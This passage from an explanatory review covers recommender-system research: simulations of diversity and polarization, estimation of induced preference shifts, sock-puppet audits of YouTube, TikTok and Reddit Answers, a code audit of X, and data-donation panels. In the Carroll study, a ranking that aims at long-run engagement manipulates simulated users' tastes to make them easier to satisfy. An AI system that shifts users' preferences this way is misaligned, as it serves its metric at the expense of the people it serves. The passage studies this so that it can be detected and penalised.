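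The researchers started from real records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They used six months of data to set up each simulation, then ran it for 24 simulated months. Each day, a simulated person made as many choices as the real person had made that day. Each choice came from the recommender's top 20 items with a probability called the *adoption rate*. Otherwise, the person chose without the recommender, from a mixture of generally popular items, their own past favourites and unfamiliar items. The recommender retrained every month. The researchers tested eight recommenders at five adoption rates, from 0 to 1, and ran each combination five times.

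The measure of diversity was the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when every item gets equal use and approaches 1 when one item gets nearly all of it. At the end of the 24 months, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had much more even listening. On Amazon, the difference between individuals was slight, but purchases across the whole population became more concentrated as adoption rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, when the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee increased by 36 per cent and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent.

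In the simulations, individual diversity fell month by month under every recommender and at every adoption rate, although the results so far resemble the paradox. Higher adoption gave people a more varied starting point, but diversity then declined in much the same way.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose one listener's Gini coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over two years without recommendations, while another's rises from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. The second person's listening is more varied than the first's throughout, but it still becomes less varied over time.

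Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory". The gap of 0.10 between the two listeners is a difference between rankings, like M_g in the previous section. The rise of 0.10 over time is a trend, and it occurs with or without recommendations. In the simulation, too, diversity declined at an adoption rate of zero, where the recommender had no influence. That decline must come from the rules for independent choice, which steer people back to past favourites and whatever is already popular.

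The measure also needs careful interpretation because it covers only items a person has chosen at least once. Someone who plays three artists once each therefore counts as perfectly diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem on Last.fm, where SpectralCF's apparent improvement came from people spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

### Tastes that move

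A more direct way to model influence is to give each user an opinion and let every recommendation shift it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat users, producers and the recommender as connected parts of one system. Each part has an internal state, such as a user's opinion, and an output, such as a click, which affects the other parts. Control engineers study how to steer such systems, and from their point of view a designer should choose a ranking based on how it will affect users over time as well as on the next click.

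In the simplest example, a user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the system shows an item with position *r* on the same scale:

x_(t+1) = (1 − α)x_t + αr_t

The number α sets how strongly each item influences a person. To maximize engagement, the system shows *r* = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and *r* = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items, and 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty.

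One remedy is to sometimes show an item with a random position. If the system does this for 20 per cent of items, a user who starts above 0.5 hovers around 0.9 instead of approaching 1, a modest improvement. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users and found that more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. As a better compromise, they suggest requiring the ranking to give each viewpoint a minimum exposure while letting it pick the items most likely to interest the user in other ways.

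The trade-off follows from the assumption that people engage more with items they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with things that enrage them, and the replies on X described in the previous section were almost unrelated to people's values. A system that maximized angry replies would show users their opponents' posts. The equation would then predict that opponents converge, because it does not account for backlash.

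### Estimating a shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate from logs how a new ranking would change people's tastes, before an operator releases it. Logs record what people saw and chose, but not what they wanted, so the method assumes a formula in which people are more likely to choose an item the better it fits their current tastes. A neural network then learns to estimate people's next tastes from their histories, by finding estimates that make their actual next choices likely under this formula.

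To forecast how a new ranking would affect a person's tastes, the software estimates their current tastes from their history. It then uses the new ranking to produce a list, simulates a choice from that list, adds the choice to the history and repeats the process. Many such runs give a range of possible future tastes.

Someone still has to decide which changes in taste are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid this decision by naming two outcomes they consider relatively safe, and flagging rankings that depart far from them. Tastes could stay the same, or they could change as they would if the system showed random items. The table gives the total value of what simulated users chose under three rankings, judged by three sets of tastes.

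| Ranking | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims at long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Aims at long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run ranking gained the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Their eventual choices had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty removed most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

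These figures rely on the simulated users' true tastes, which no operator could see. When the researchers trained and judged the rankings with the learned model instead, the version with the penalty still scored much higher than the one without it. But the model overestimated the version without the penalty, putting the sum of its three scores at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. Overestimates are the more serious kind of error in a safety check because they can hide harm.

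Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. They expect real people's tastes to change in more complicated ways. A wrong formula for how users choose would also distort the estimates, although researchers could partly detect the error by checking how well the formula predicts new choices. Random recommendations are a debatable standard for natural change, since many people would abandon a service that offered nothing else.

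### What depends on the simulated users

Winecoff and colleagues compare four simulation studies of *filter bubbles*, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two found that the recommender's feedback loop caused the narrowing. The other two attributed it to users' own preferences and behaviour, and one of these found that recommendations could prevent narrowing that would otherwise occur. The second two gave users biases that the first two left out, which might explain the disagreement. But the studies also measured different things, such as changes within one person and overlap between people, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

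Assumptions about users also limit what simulations can show about remedies. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tested whether two methods of promoting less popular items keep working over 50 rounds of retraining. Both kept working on a dense set of film ratings when the researchers applied them strongly, but they sometimes achieved little on sparser data from the review site Epinions. The simulated users chose at random from 30 recommendations and gave any item they chose about four stars. The study therefore can't show whether real people would have accepted the less popular items, as the researchers partly concede.

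Simplified models of users are less of a problem when the recommender being tested is real. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) ran artificial users without preferences against a large recommender in commercial use, so any pattern in the recommendations had to come from the system. Each user began with a random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. Popularity jumped to about the 83rd percentile with the first recommendation, then drifted slightly downwards on average, although 41 per cent of individual paths trended upwards. An audit of only the first recommendation would have found the jump but missed these later trends. Outsiders can run similar tests with automated accounts on live platforms.

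### Checks against real behaviour

Researchers can validate simulated users by comparing them with logs or study participants. *UserArena* (2026) describes an unusually demanding check on a shopping service. The operator had already compared two rankings in a real A/B test, so the researchers ran the same rankings on 10,000 simulated users with each of eight simulators and compared the change in click-through rate with the real result. All eight simulators got the direction right, but the size of the simulated effect ranged from 0.4 per cent of the real one to more than double it. The best simulator produced 71 per cent of the real effect. Because the check used only one pair of rankings, even the agreement on direction is weak evidence that the simulators are accurate.

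Bougie and Watanabe (2025) built *SimUSER*, which simulates users with language models that have personas and memories. They report that its simulated users behaved more like real people than earlier ones did, and that a recommender tuned with *SimUSER* drew more engagement from real users.

These checks concern clicks and engagement, which operators can already measure quickly. A simulation that reproduces this week's clicks could still be wrong about users' beliefs or tastes in three years, and testing those predictions would require the multi-year records that the Dagstuhl group found to be lacking.

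How much this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two famous models. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working water model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the Bay, and used it to evaluate a proposed dam. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do serious ecological damage. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation left out almost everything about real cities. It showed that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

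Most simulations of ranking systems resemble Schelling's model of segregation. They are useful for showing that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, but they don't show how strong the mechanism is on a particular platform. A regulator who treated their figures as forecasts would be using them as if they were the Bay model, which was calibrated against measurements of San Francisco Bay.

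### Signs to look for on a live platform

In the urn model, one extra click at the start raises a song's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. An operator could test for a similar effect by giving a random sample of new items a few extra early showings, then comparing them with other new items months later. If the boosted items are still ahead, the system is preserving the advantage of early luck. Observing that some items stay popular would not show this, because good items stay popular too.

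Monitors should also count the people who leave. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. The system has something to recommend to 40 per cent of group 1 and 50 per cent of group 2. Users who receive nothing leave, and the newcomers who replace them join each group in proportion to its current size. If this happens in every round, group 1 shrinks on average to about 11 per cent of users within 20 rounds. The share of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45 to 49 per cent over the same period, so the operator's dashboard would show an improvement. Simulations often overlook departures to a rival. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists five simulation tools, only one of which directly supports competing algorithms and lets users choose among them.

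Barlacchi and colleagues' results are a reason to measure diversity every month, separately for individuals and for the whole population, and to do the same for a holdback group. A fall in individual diversity suggests that the ranking is the cause only if the gap between the holdback group and other users widens. Such comparisons require a record of which ranking was running when people made their choices, which Chaney and colleagues asked operators to keep.

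## Audits with automated accounts, repeated queries and published code

An audit is a systematic test of a deployed system to answer stated questions, usually run by someone other than the system's operator. Outside auditors can't normally change a ranking, so they vary the information the system receives about the user. They run automated accounts (sock puppets), which use scripts to imitate users, and record what each account receives. With a search engine, they can also send the same query many times. X is unusual in that auditors can read some of its code.

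### From a worry to a measurement

The claim that TikTok harms young people's mental health is too broad to test. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, suggest breaking such claims down into risk scenarios with five parts: the affected party, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's involvement and the wider impact on society. In their example, someone in their early twenties is going through a personal crisis. TikTok's "For You" recommender shows them too many videos about self-harm, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults.

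Automated accounts can test the recommender's part in this scenario. Meßmer and Degeling propose accounts registered as 18- to 25-year-olds that scroll for an hour a day, pause on videos about depression and search for related topics. The auditors have to define "excessive" and find a reliable way to label the videos. Even then, auditors would learn little from the test about harm to individuals or society, so Meßmer and Degeling suggest combining it with other methods, such as a user survey.

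*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) sets out several more decisions needed to design the test. Here the outcome is the share of videos about self-harm, and the treatment is pausing on videos about depression. A comparison account has the same age, phone and location but never pauses. The auditors also need a twin of the comparison account, because two identical accounts rarely receive identical feeds. Suppose self-harm videos make up 12 per cent of the feed of the account that pauses, and 2 and 4 per cent of the twins' feeds. Pausing then seems to add about 9 points, and the 2-point difference between the twins is a rough measure of the noise. A real audit would repeat this with many accounts.

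Auditors need to take particular care with location and history. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, set browsers to Kyrgyz and ran them on machines physically in the country. It used each automated account only once, so that nothing the account had watched could affect a later run. It also recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately. Separate records matter because, according to Meßmer and Degeling, such features are separate products with their own objectives.

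Labelling errors matter most when the content is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of self-harm videos but also flags 2 per cent of all other videos. In a feed where 1 per cent of videos concern self-harm, it will flag 2.9 per cent of videos, nearly three times the true share. In a feed where the true share is 10 per cent, it will flag 11.3 per cent. The measured gap between the two feeds is 8.4 points, close to the true gap of 9. Comparisons between accounts are therefore more reliable than estimates of how common something is, provided the classifier makes the same kinds of error in both feeds.

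Repeating an audit can show whether a platform's remedy worked, though audits can be gamed like any other indicator. Meßmer and Degeling point out, for example, that if a platform bans certain hashtags, an audit that counts them would show an improvement even if users had switched to other ones.

### Following YouTube's recommendations

The best-known audits of this kind tested whether YouTube leads viewers towards political extremes. They describe YouTube's system as it was several years ago, but their designs are still useful. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts for the largest of these audits, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*.

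To place a video on a political scale, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those users followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing figures would score +0.5. The researchers divided the scale from −1 to +1 into five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one group. It then recorded its homepage and followed 20 successive "up next" recommendations.

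The first video on the homepage matched the account's own group 58 per cent of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5 per cent for very-right ones. The trails gave less support to the rabbit-hole idea. By the end of the trails, very-right accounts received 37 per cent more very-right recommendations than at the start, but there was no lasting increase in very-left recommendations for very-left accounts. The average slant of videos that matched an account's politics barely became more extreme, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones.

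Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of accounts received at least one. These figures are consistent, since a 2 per cent chance at each of 20 independent steps would give about a third of accounts at least one such recommendation. But the list includes categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as QAnon and white-identity channels, and many viewers would not consider recommendations from those two categories harmful.

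The researchers concluded that YouTube's algorithm had a right-wing bias. Even accounts trained on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos got homepages that leaned heavily to the right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit that used 360 accounts in six political groups, reached the opposite conclusion. The two teams grouped and trained their accounts differently, so neither result should be quoted as a fixed property of YouTube.

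These results also do not directly measure misalignment, which is defined by comparing two rankings for the same people, because Haroon and colleagues compared different profiles under one ranking. If an account watches only far-right videos and is then recommended more of them, this shows that YouTube personalizes, but not that a real viewer with those tastes would have watched fewer far-right videos without the recommendations.

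### Separating the recommender's pull from the viewer's choices

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this problem by basing automated accounts on real people. They chose 125 stretches of viewing, each 120 videos long, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing had been logged over 15 months. They took 93 of these from a far-right group that accounted for only 1.12 per cent of all the histories, because a random sample would have contained too few such viewers.

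For each history, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. The control account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules: one always took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers defined the viewer's preference as a difference:

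preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

Suppose the person's next 60 videos have an average partisan score of 0.20 and the account that follows the sidebar averages 0.12. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.12, which might suggest that YouTube pushes this viewer to the right. The comparison shows that the viewer went 0.08 further right than the recommendations led.

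Across 1,304 runs, the rule-following accounts watched videos that were on average less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They remained on the homepage for longer, and the delay was greater after the 120-video history.

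This is good evidence against a strong short-run pull towards extremes on the YouTube of that period. However, "preference" here includes any effect that earlier recommendations had already had on the viewer, because the real histories came from people who were using YouTube with its recommendations on. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, that change would be counted as the person's own preference. A window of 60 videos is too short to detect such a slow change.

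Scripts that blindly follow recommendations find their way to extreme content, yet studies of real viewing suggest that recommendations are not the main route to it. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) offer an explanation, using a simulation in which users value some items more than others. Extreme content interests few people, and most pass over it when they have a choice.

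To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose two of ten recommended videos are extreme. A script that picks at random watches an extreme one 20 per cent of the time. If a typical viewer is ten times as likely to pick any given ordinary video as any given extreme one, the chance falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 80), or 2.4 per cent. The system learns from those choices and may recommend extreme videos less often. But for a viewer with the opposite preference, the chance is 20 ÷ (20 + 8), or 71 per cent. The paradox is therefore reassuring about typical viewers but offers little reassurance about the few already drawn to such material, the people Haroon and colleagues worry about most.

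### TikTok, week after week

Most audits measure a system only once. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) repeated theirs for 27 weeks, from 30 April to 11 November 2024, in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones. The accounts were Democratic or Republican in New York, Texas and Georgia, and Georgia also had a neutral group.

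TikTok infers location from both GPS and the network, so the researchers faked each phone's GPS position and routed its traffic through a server matched to the assigned state before installing the app. Partisan accounts watched up to 400 videos from one side's channels over a day, then watched whatever appeared in the For You feed for six days. The researchers then reset the phones to factory settings. Of 567 planned runs, 323 succeeded, yielding 284,093 recommendations. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote, using transcripts that were available for only 26 per cent of the recommendations.

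Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content favourable to the other side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats. The researchers built 48 models of a feed based only on public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the actual skew was much larger than in the models.

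The cause is still unclear. The models could not include data that only TikTok holds, such as how long people watch each video, which matters a great deal to a feed of this kind. TikTok may also have been responding partly to a difference in style between the training videos, since 8 of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels were more often independent creators. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they cannot identify the mechanism.

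Each week, the audit measured how far each group's feed leaned, calculated as the share of political videos favouring Republicans minus the share favouring Democrats. Both groups' feeds became more one-sided as the election approached, while the imbalance between the parties stayed fairly stable. The trend cannot come from accounts ageing or from a change in the training channels, because every account was new and the channels stayed the same. It could come from a change in TikTok's ranking, from campaigns posting more videos or from real users becoming more partisan, and the audit could not separate these explanations.

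The TikTok audit followed new accounts for their first week in each of 27 rounds, rather than following the same accounts for 27 weeks. It ended when TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts, so there is no comparison with the months after the election. Haroon and colleagues set up a website to publish daily YouTube recommendations for left, moderate and right accounts, which is closer to continuous monitoring.

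Automated accounts have no political attitudes, so audits that use them can't measure whether recommendations change people's minds. Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This supports the finding about exposure, although the sample was not representative and people were recalling up to a year of viewing. It doesn't show that the videos changed anyone's mind. When researchers gave people slanted or balanced YouTube recommendations in a single session, the effects on polarization were limited (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*).

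### Asking a search engine the same question twice

Auditors study search engines mainly by sending queries. To test whether location affects results, an auditor can send the same query at the same moment from two cities, and twice from each city to measure the noise. Suppose two lists of ten results from the same city have eight in common. Their Jaccard index, the overlap measure from the simulation studies, is 8/12, or 0.67. If lists from different cities have seven in common, the index is 7/13, or 0.54. Only the drop from 0.67 to 0.54 is evidence that location affects the results.

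Repetition matters even more for generated answers. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, published in September 2026, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan audited Reddit Answers, which writes a single answer from posts and comments it finds across the discussion site Reddit. They took a year of posts from 20 communities that give advice or support, ten large and ten small, and had a language model condense posts into short questions. They sent the 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times, with about five hours between runs.

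| Agreement between runs | Large communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median overlap of sources (Jaccard index) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of the answers' text (1 = same) | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Someone who asked each question once before a policy change and once after it would find different sources for 58 per cent of the large communities' questions and 75 per cent of the small communities' questions, even if the policy had no effect. Goyal and colleagues traced nearly all the variation to the retrieval step. When two runs for the large communities used the same sources, the text was almost identical 90 per cent of the time, compared with one in 8,657 pairs when the sources differed. According to Goyal and colleagues, other researchers have found similar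 inconsistency in Google's AI Overviews.

A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and only about a sixth of the retrieved posts came from the community where the question was originally asked. For questions from small communities, roughly two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. A parent who would have asked a small, specialised group may therefore get an answer based mostly on discussions in larger groups.

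Goyal and colleagues argue that better matches elsewhere do not explain this. For 79 per cent of questions in a subsample, no retrieved post was closer in meaning to the question than the post the question was based on. That is a very demanding benchmark, since the language model wrote the question from that post. A fairer comparison is between retrieved posts from inside and outside the original community, and those from inside were only marginally closer in meaning to the question. Leaving the community therefore seems to have made little difference to relevance.

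The audit's findings about which comments get into an answer are clearer. The median selected comment had a higher score from users' votes than 91 per cent of comments in the same discussion, compared with 45 per cent for the median unselected comment. Selected comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, and the others after 5.9 hours. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1 per cent of all comments but only 0.5 per cent of those selected. Formal writing raised the odds of selection, and personal experience lowered them. Reddit's voters also favoured formal writing over personal experience, but their votes and the comments' positions accounted for only 37 per cent of the disadvantage for personal experience.

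The system then rewrote most of the remaining personal testimony. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3 per cent of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06 per cent in the answers. General-purpose models that answered the same questions from web searches also used few such words, though more than Reddit Answers did. "This treatment made me ill" and "this treatment can cause illness" are different kinds of evidence, and a reader may be unable to tell which one an answer is based on. These findings are associations, because the researchers could not change one feature of a comment while keeping the rest the same. They also did not test how readers interpret the answers.

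Goyal and colleagues say they measured short-term stability, not change over time. They kept the runs close together so that new posts and votes would not mix with the system's own randomness. But their design provides the noise estimate that a longer study would need. An auditor could run the questions three times now and three more times a year later. If sources overlapped by 0.60 within each set of runs but by only 0.35 between the two sets, the difference would reflect a real change in either Reddit Answers or the discussions it searches. Such a study could also test for a feedback loop in which comments chosen for answers collect more votes and so become more likely to be chosen again.

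### Reading X's code

All these audits observe a system's outputs. Source code can suggest why the system produces them, but auditors rarely have access to it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one, of news apps, in which researchers had inspected source code directly. In November 2026 they published an audit of about 615,000 lines of code that X had released in September 2025.

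Reading from top to bottom would have been hopeless, so they worked backwards. They started with the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. At every step they checked that the live feed could actually reach the code in question. They stopped when a trail ended inside the release or led to something X had not published, which they call a dead end. They then sorted the components into four classes:

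| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for ranking |
| II | The rule, but not the values in use | A discount for posts by strangers, 0.75 by default |
| III | Only the request to an outside system and its reply | Labels from X's language model, Grok |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds |

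The most important decisions were mostly in the less visible classes. The code shows that one model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but the release doesn't include the model. All 30 weights for the predictions are set to 0.0, a placeholder that X can replace when the system runs. Grok can label a post as spam or "low quality", and filters can act on some of its labels, but the release contains neither Grok's instructions nor definitions of the labels. Most of the Grok features are off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X has switched them on. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such gaps.

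In X's published code, one Grok label classifies a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But the code can record how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received, if X turns that logging on. No automated account could have revealed this logging, because it leaves no trace in the feed.

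The check for unreachable code also prevented mistakes. In the 2025 release, the 2023 boosts for paying subscribers have either been removed or remain in code that the feed no longer uses, along with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who searched for the word "verified" could easily have reported that X still used a boost it had abandoned.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten version of the code. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine that version, and the August release has since made weights public. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

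Published code can help researchers design much more precise tests. In the code X released in 2025, an author's paid verification is still an input to the ranking model, but nobody outside X knows whether it raises or lowers a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with that input switched on and off, which researchers might be able to do under European law.

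## Recordings of what real users see and click

To find out what a ranking system shows real people, rather than the invented users behind automated accounts, researchers ask volunteers for records of their own use. This is called data donation. European law also lets researchers request data from the largest platforms, but the process was still slow in September 2026, according to a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

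Recording what users see is harder than recording what they click. Clicks leave a trail of web addresses, but an item that someone scrolled past often leaves no record outside the platform.

### Extensions, screenshots and exported files

A browser extension can save each page as it appears to the user. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes one built at GESIS, a German social science institute. It logs clicks and scrolling, and stores the page's HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page. Ramirez and colleagues warn that logging only the addresses and downloading the pages later distorts the record, mainly because the researchers' computer may be blocked by a paywall or lack the volunteer's login and personal recommendations. Changes to the page since the visit matter less.

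Screen capture takes frequent pictures of the display, so it can cover apps as well as websites, but software then has to recognise the text and links in the pictures. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, chose HTML partly because a program can read the links from it directly. *Rally and WebScience* (2022) describes a different method, used by Citizen Browser, a project of the news organisation The Markup. Participants logged in to Facebook in a special browser, which periodically opened and saved their feeds automatically. This captures a real person's personalised feed, but the person may not have seen the saved version.

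Volunteers can also export their history from a platform or browser and share the file with researchers. The file may cover months or years before the study began. But the platform decides what goes into it, and a list of videos watched doesn't show which others the platform offered. The format can also change. Robertson and colleagues used participants' Google activity histories in 2018 but had to find another method in 2020 because Google had altered the system.

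All these methods have gaps. A desktop extension misses phones, where much social media use takes place. The National Internet Observatory, a large panel run from Northeastern University in Boston, therefore offers phone apps too, but many phones shut them down to save battery, according to its *FAQ*. The panel's browser extension does not record private windows.

### Consent, privacy and people who decline

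A browsing record can reveal an illness, a debt or an affair, and removing names is not enough to make it anonymous, partly because people search for their own names. The National Internet Observatory therefore promises pseudonymity: it replaces each person's name with a number. Approved researchers analyse the records on the observatory's computers and may take away only aggregate results.

GESIS Surf removes some information before it leaves the volunteer's device. For sites such as webmail, the extension sends the site's name but not the page. For pornography sites, it withholds the name too. Volunteers can also switch on a private mode for 15 minutes at a time. These protections are sensible, but they leave gaps where a study of harm may most need data. For example, a volunteer may well pause the recording before looking at videos about self-harm.

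Studies differ in what happens to participants' data when they withdraw. Participants can leave the Observatory at any time, but it keeps their data indefinitely so that it can tell who has opted out. This purpose justifies keeping an email address more than it justifies keeping a browsing history. Under the consent form in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of YouTube, participants could ask the researchers to delete everything the extension had collected.

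Many people never join. After seeing an online advertisement, the Observatory's recruits must download the software, consent, answer a survey, activate the software and keep it running for 30 days. If 70 per cent of people continued at each of these five steps, only 17 per cent would finish. Those who finish are probably less worried about privacy than average, and perhaps more in need of the payment.

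Researchers can correct for some of these differences by weighting:

weight of a group = its share of the population ÷ its share of the panel

Suppose people over 65 make up 20 per cent of adults but 10 per cent of a panel. Each older member then gets a weight of 2 and each younger member 0.89. If unreliable sites account for 5 per cent of older members' news visits and 1 per cent of younger members', weighting raises the average from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. But if most older people decline to join, and those who decline average 8 per cent, the true figure is closer to 2.4 than to 1.8 per cent. Researchers cannot detect this error by weighting for age, because the method works only if the older people who joined resemble those who did not.

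### Google Search in two American elections

Robertson and colleagues used a browser extension to record what Google showed people and what they did next, around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. They recruited participants through surveys that asked about party and age. In 2018 they included many strong partisans, because earlier research had found that a few such people account for most visits to unreliable news. The 2020 survey used quotas for race, gender and age, but the people who agreed to install the extension were not a random subset.

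The extension saved 105,327 pages of Google results from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The version published in *Nature* in 2023 covered 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University, and reached the same conclusion.

The researchers compared the links on the results page (exposure), the links people visited within a minute of seeing that page (follows), and all the news sites in their browsing history (overall engagement). They used a large Twitter sample to score each site from −1 (shared only by registered Democrats) to +1 (shared only by registered Republicans).

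The researchers gave more weight to links near the top of a results page. For each position, they averaged the scores of the news links down to that point, then averaged those averages. If a page has two news links, scoring +0.6 and −0.2 in that order, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so the page scores 0.4. In the opposite order, it scores 0.

The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

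| Partisan gap in news | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, Google showed strong Republicans slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words people searched for. After the same adjustment, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning links than independents did, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no comparable difference in the links they followed.

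Unreliable news was rare in search results. A link to an unreliable site appeared on about 2 per cent of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and on 0.7 per cent in 2020. In both years, about 12 per cent of participants made 90 per cent of all visits to such sites.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices drive partisan news use more than Google's algorithm does. The comparison between shown and followed links supports this well, because people chose from pages that also offered other links. The figures for overall visits support it less well, because someone who reached a partisan site through a Facebook feed counts as having chosen it, even though Facebook's ranking system may have shown it to them.

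The study also covers only desktop computers and the first page of results. Because it gives every article on a site the same score, it would not detect a search engine steering Republicans and Democrats towards different articles in the same newspaper.

### A standing panel

Robertson and colleagues had to build a browser extension and recruit people to use it for each of their studies. The National Internet Observatory, funded by the US National Science Foundation, maintains a panel for many research teams to share. It began collecting browser data in November 2022. About 10,000 people have taken part, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active, according to the Observatory's *For Researchers*.

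One of its first projects repeated the Google study. The Network Science Institute's *The National Internet Observatory welcomes its first external researchers* (2025) reports that in 2023 the researchers again found no partisan difference in what Google showed people, this time with three times as many participants and in weeks instead of three years. They then found that liberals and conservatives saw similar information on Google and Reddit, but very different information on Facebook and X.

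By June 2025 the National Internet Observatory had 13 research projects, based on proposals from more than 50 academics, on topics such as social media and depression. So far it has produced more data than findings. Its *Beyond APIs* (2026) lists the records that researchers can apply to use, which cover Google and Bing searches, time spent on web pages, and conversations with the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini. The Observatory was still preparing to release data on social media and phone apps, which researchers need to study feeds.

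### The same clicks from different causes

Ranking may not have caused the differences on Facebook and X, because people on those platforms also choose whom to follow. In these invented examples, each person sees 100 political posts and clicks on ten. "Own" means the person's political side, and "other" means the opposing side.

| Main cause | Posts available, own / other | Posts shown, own / other | Chance of a click, own / other | Clicks, own / other |
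|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to click | 50% / 50% | 50 / 50 | 16% / 4% | 8 / 2 |
| Ranking | 50% / 50% | 80 / 20 | 10% / 10% | 8 / 2 |
| Choice of whom to follow | 80% / 20% | 80 / 20 | 10% / 10% | 8 / 2 |

A researcher with only click data would find the same correlation between people's politics and what they read in all three cases. With a record of exposure as well, the researcher could identify the first case, in which the person saw an even mix and mostly clicked on one side, but couldn't tell the other two apart.

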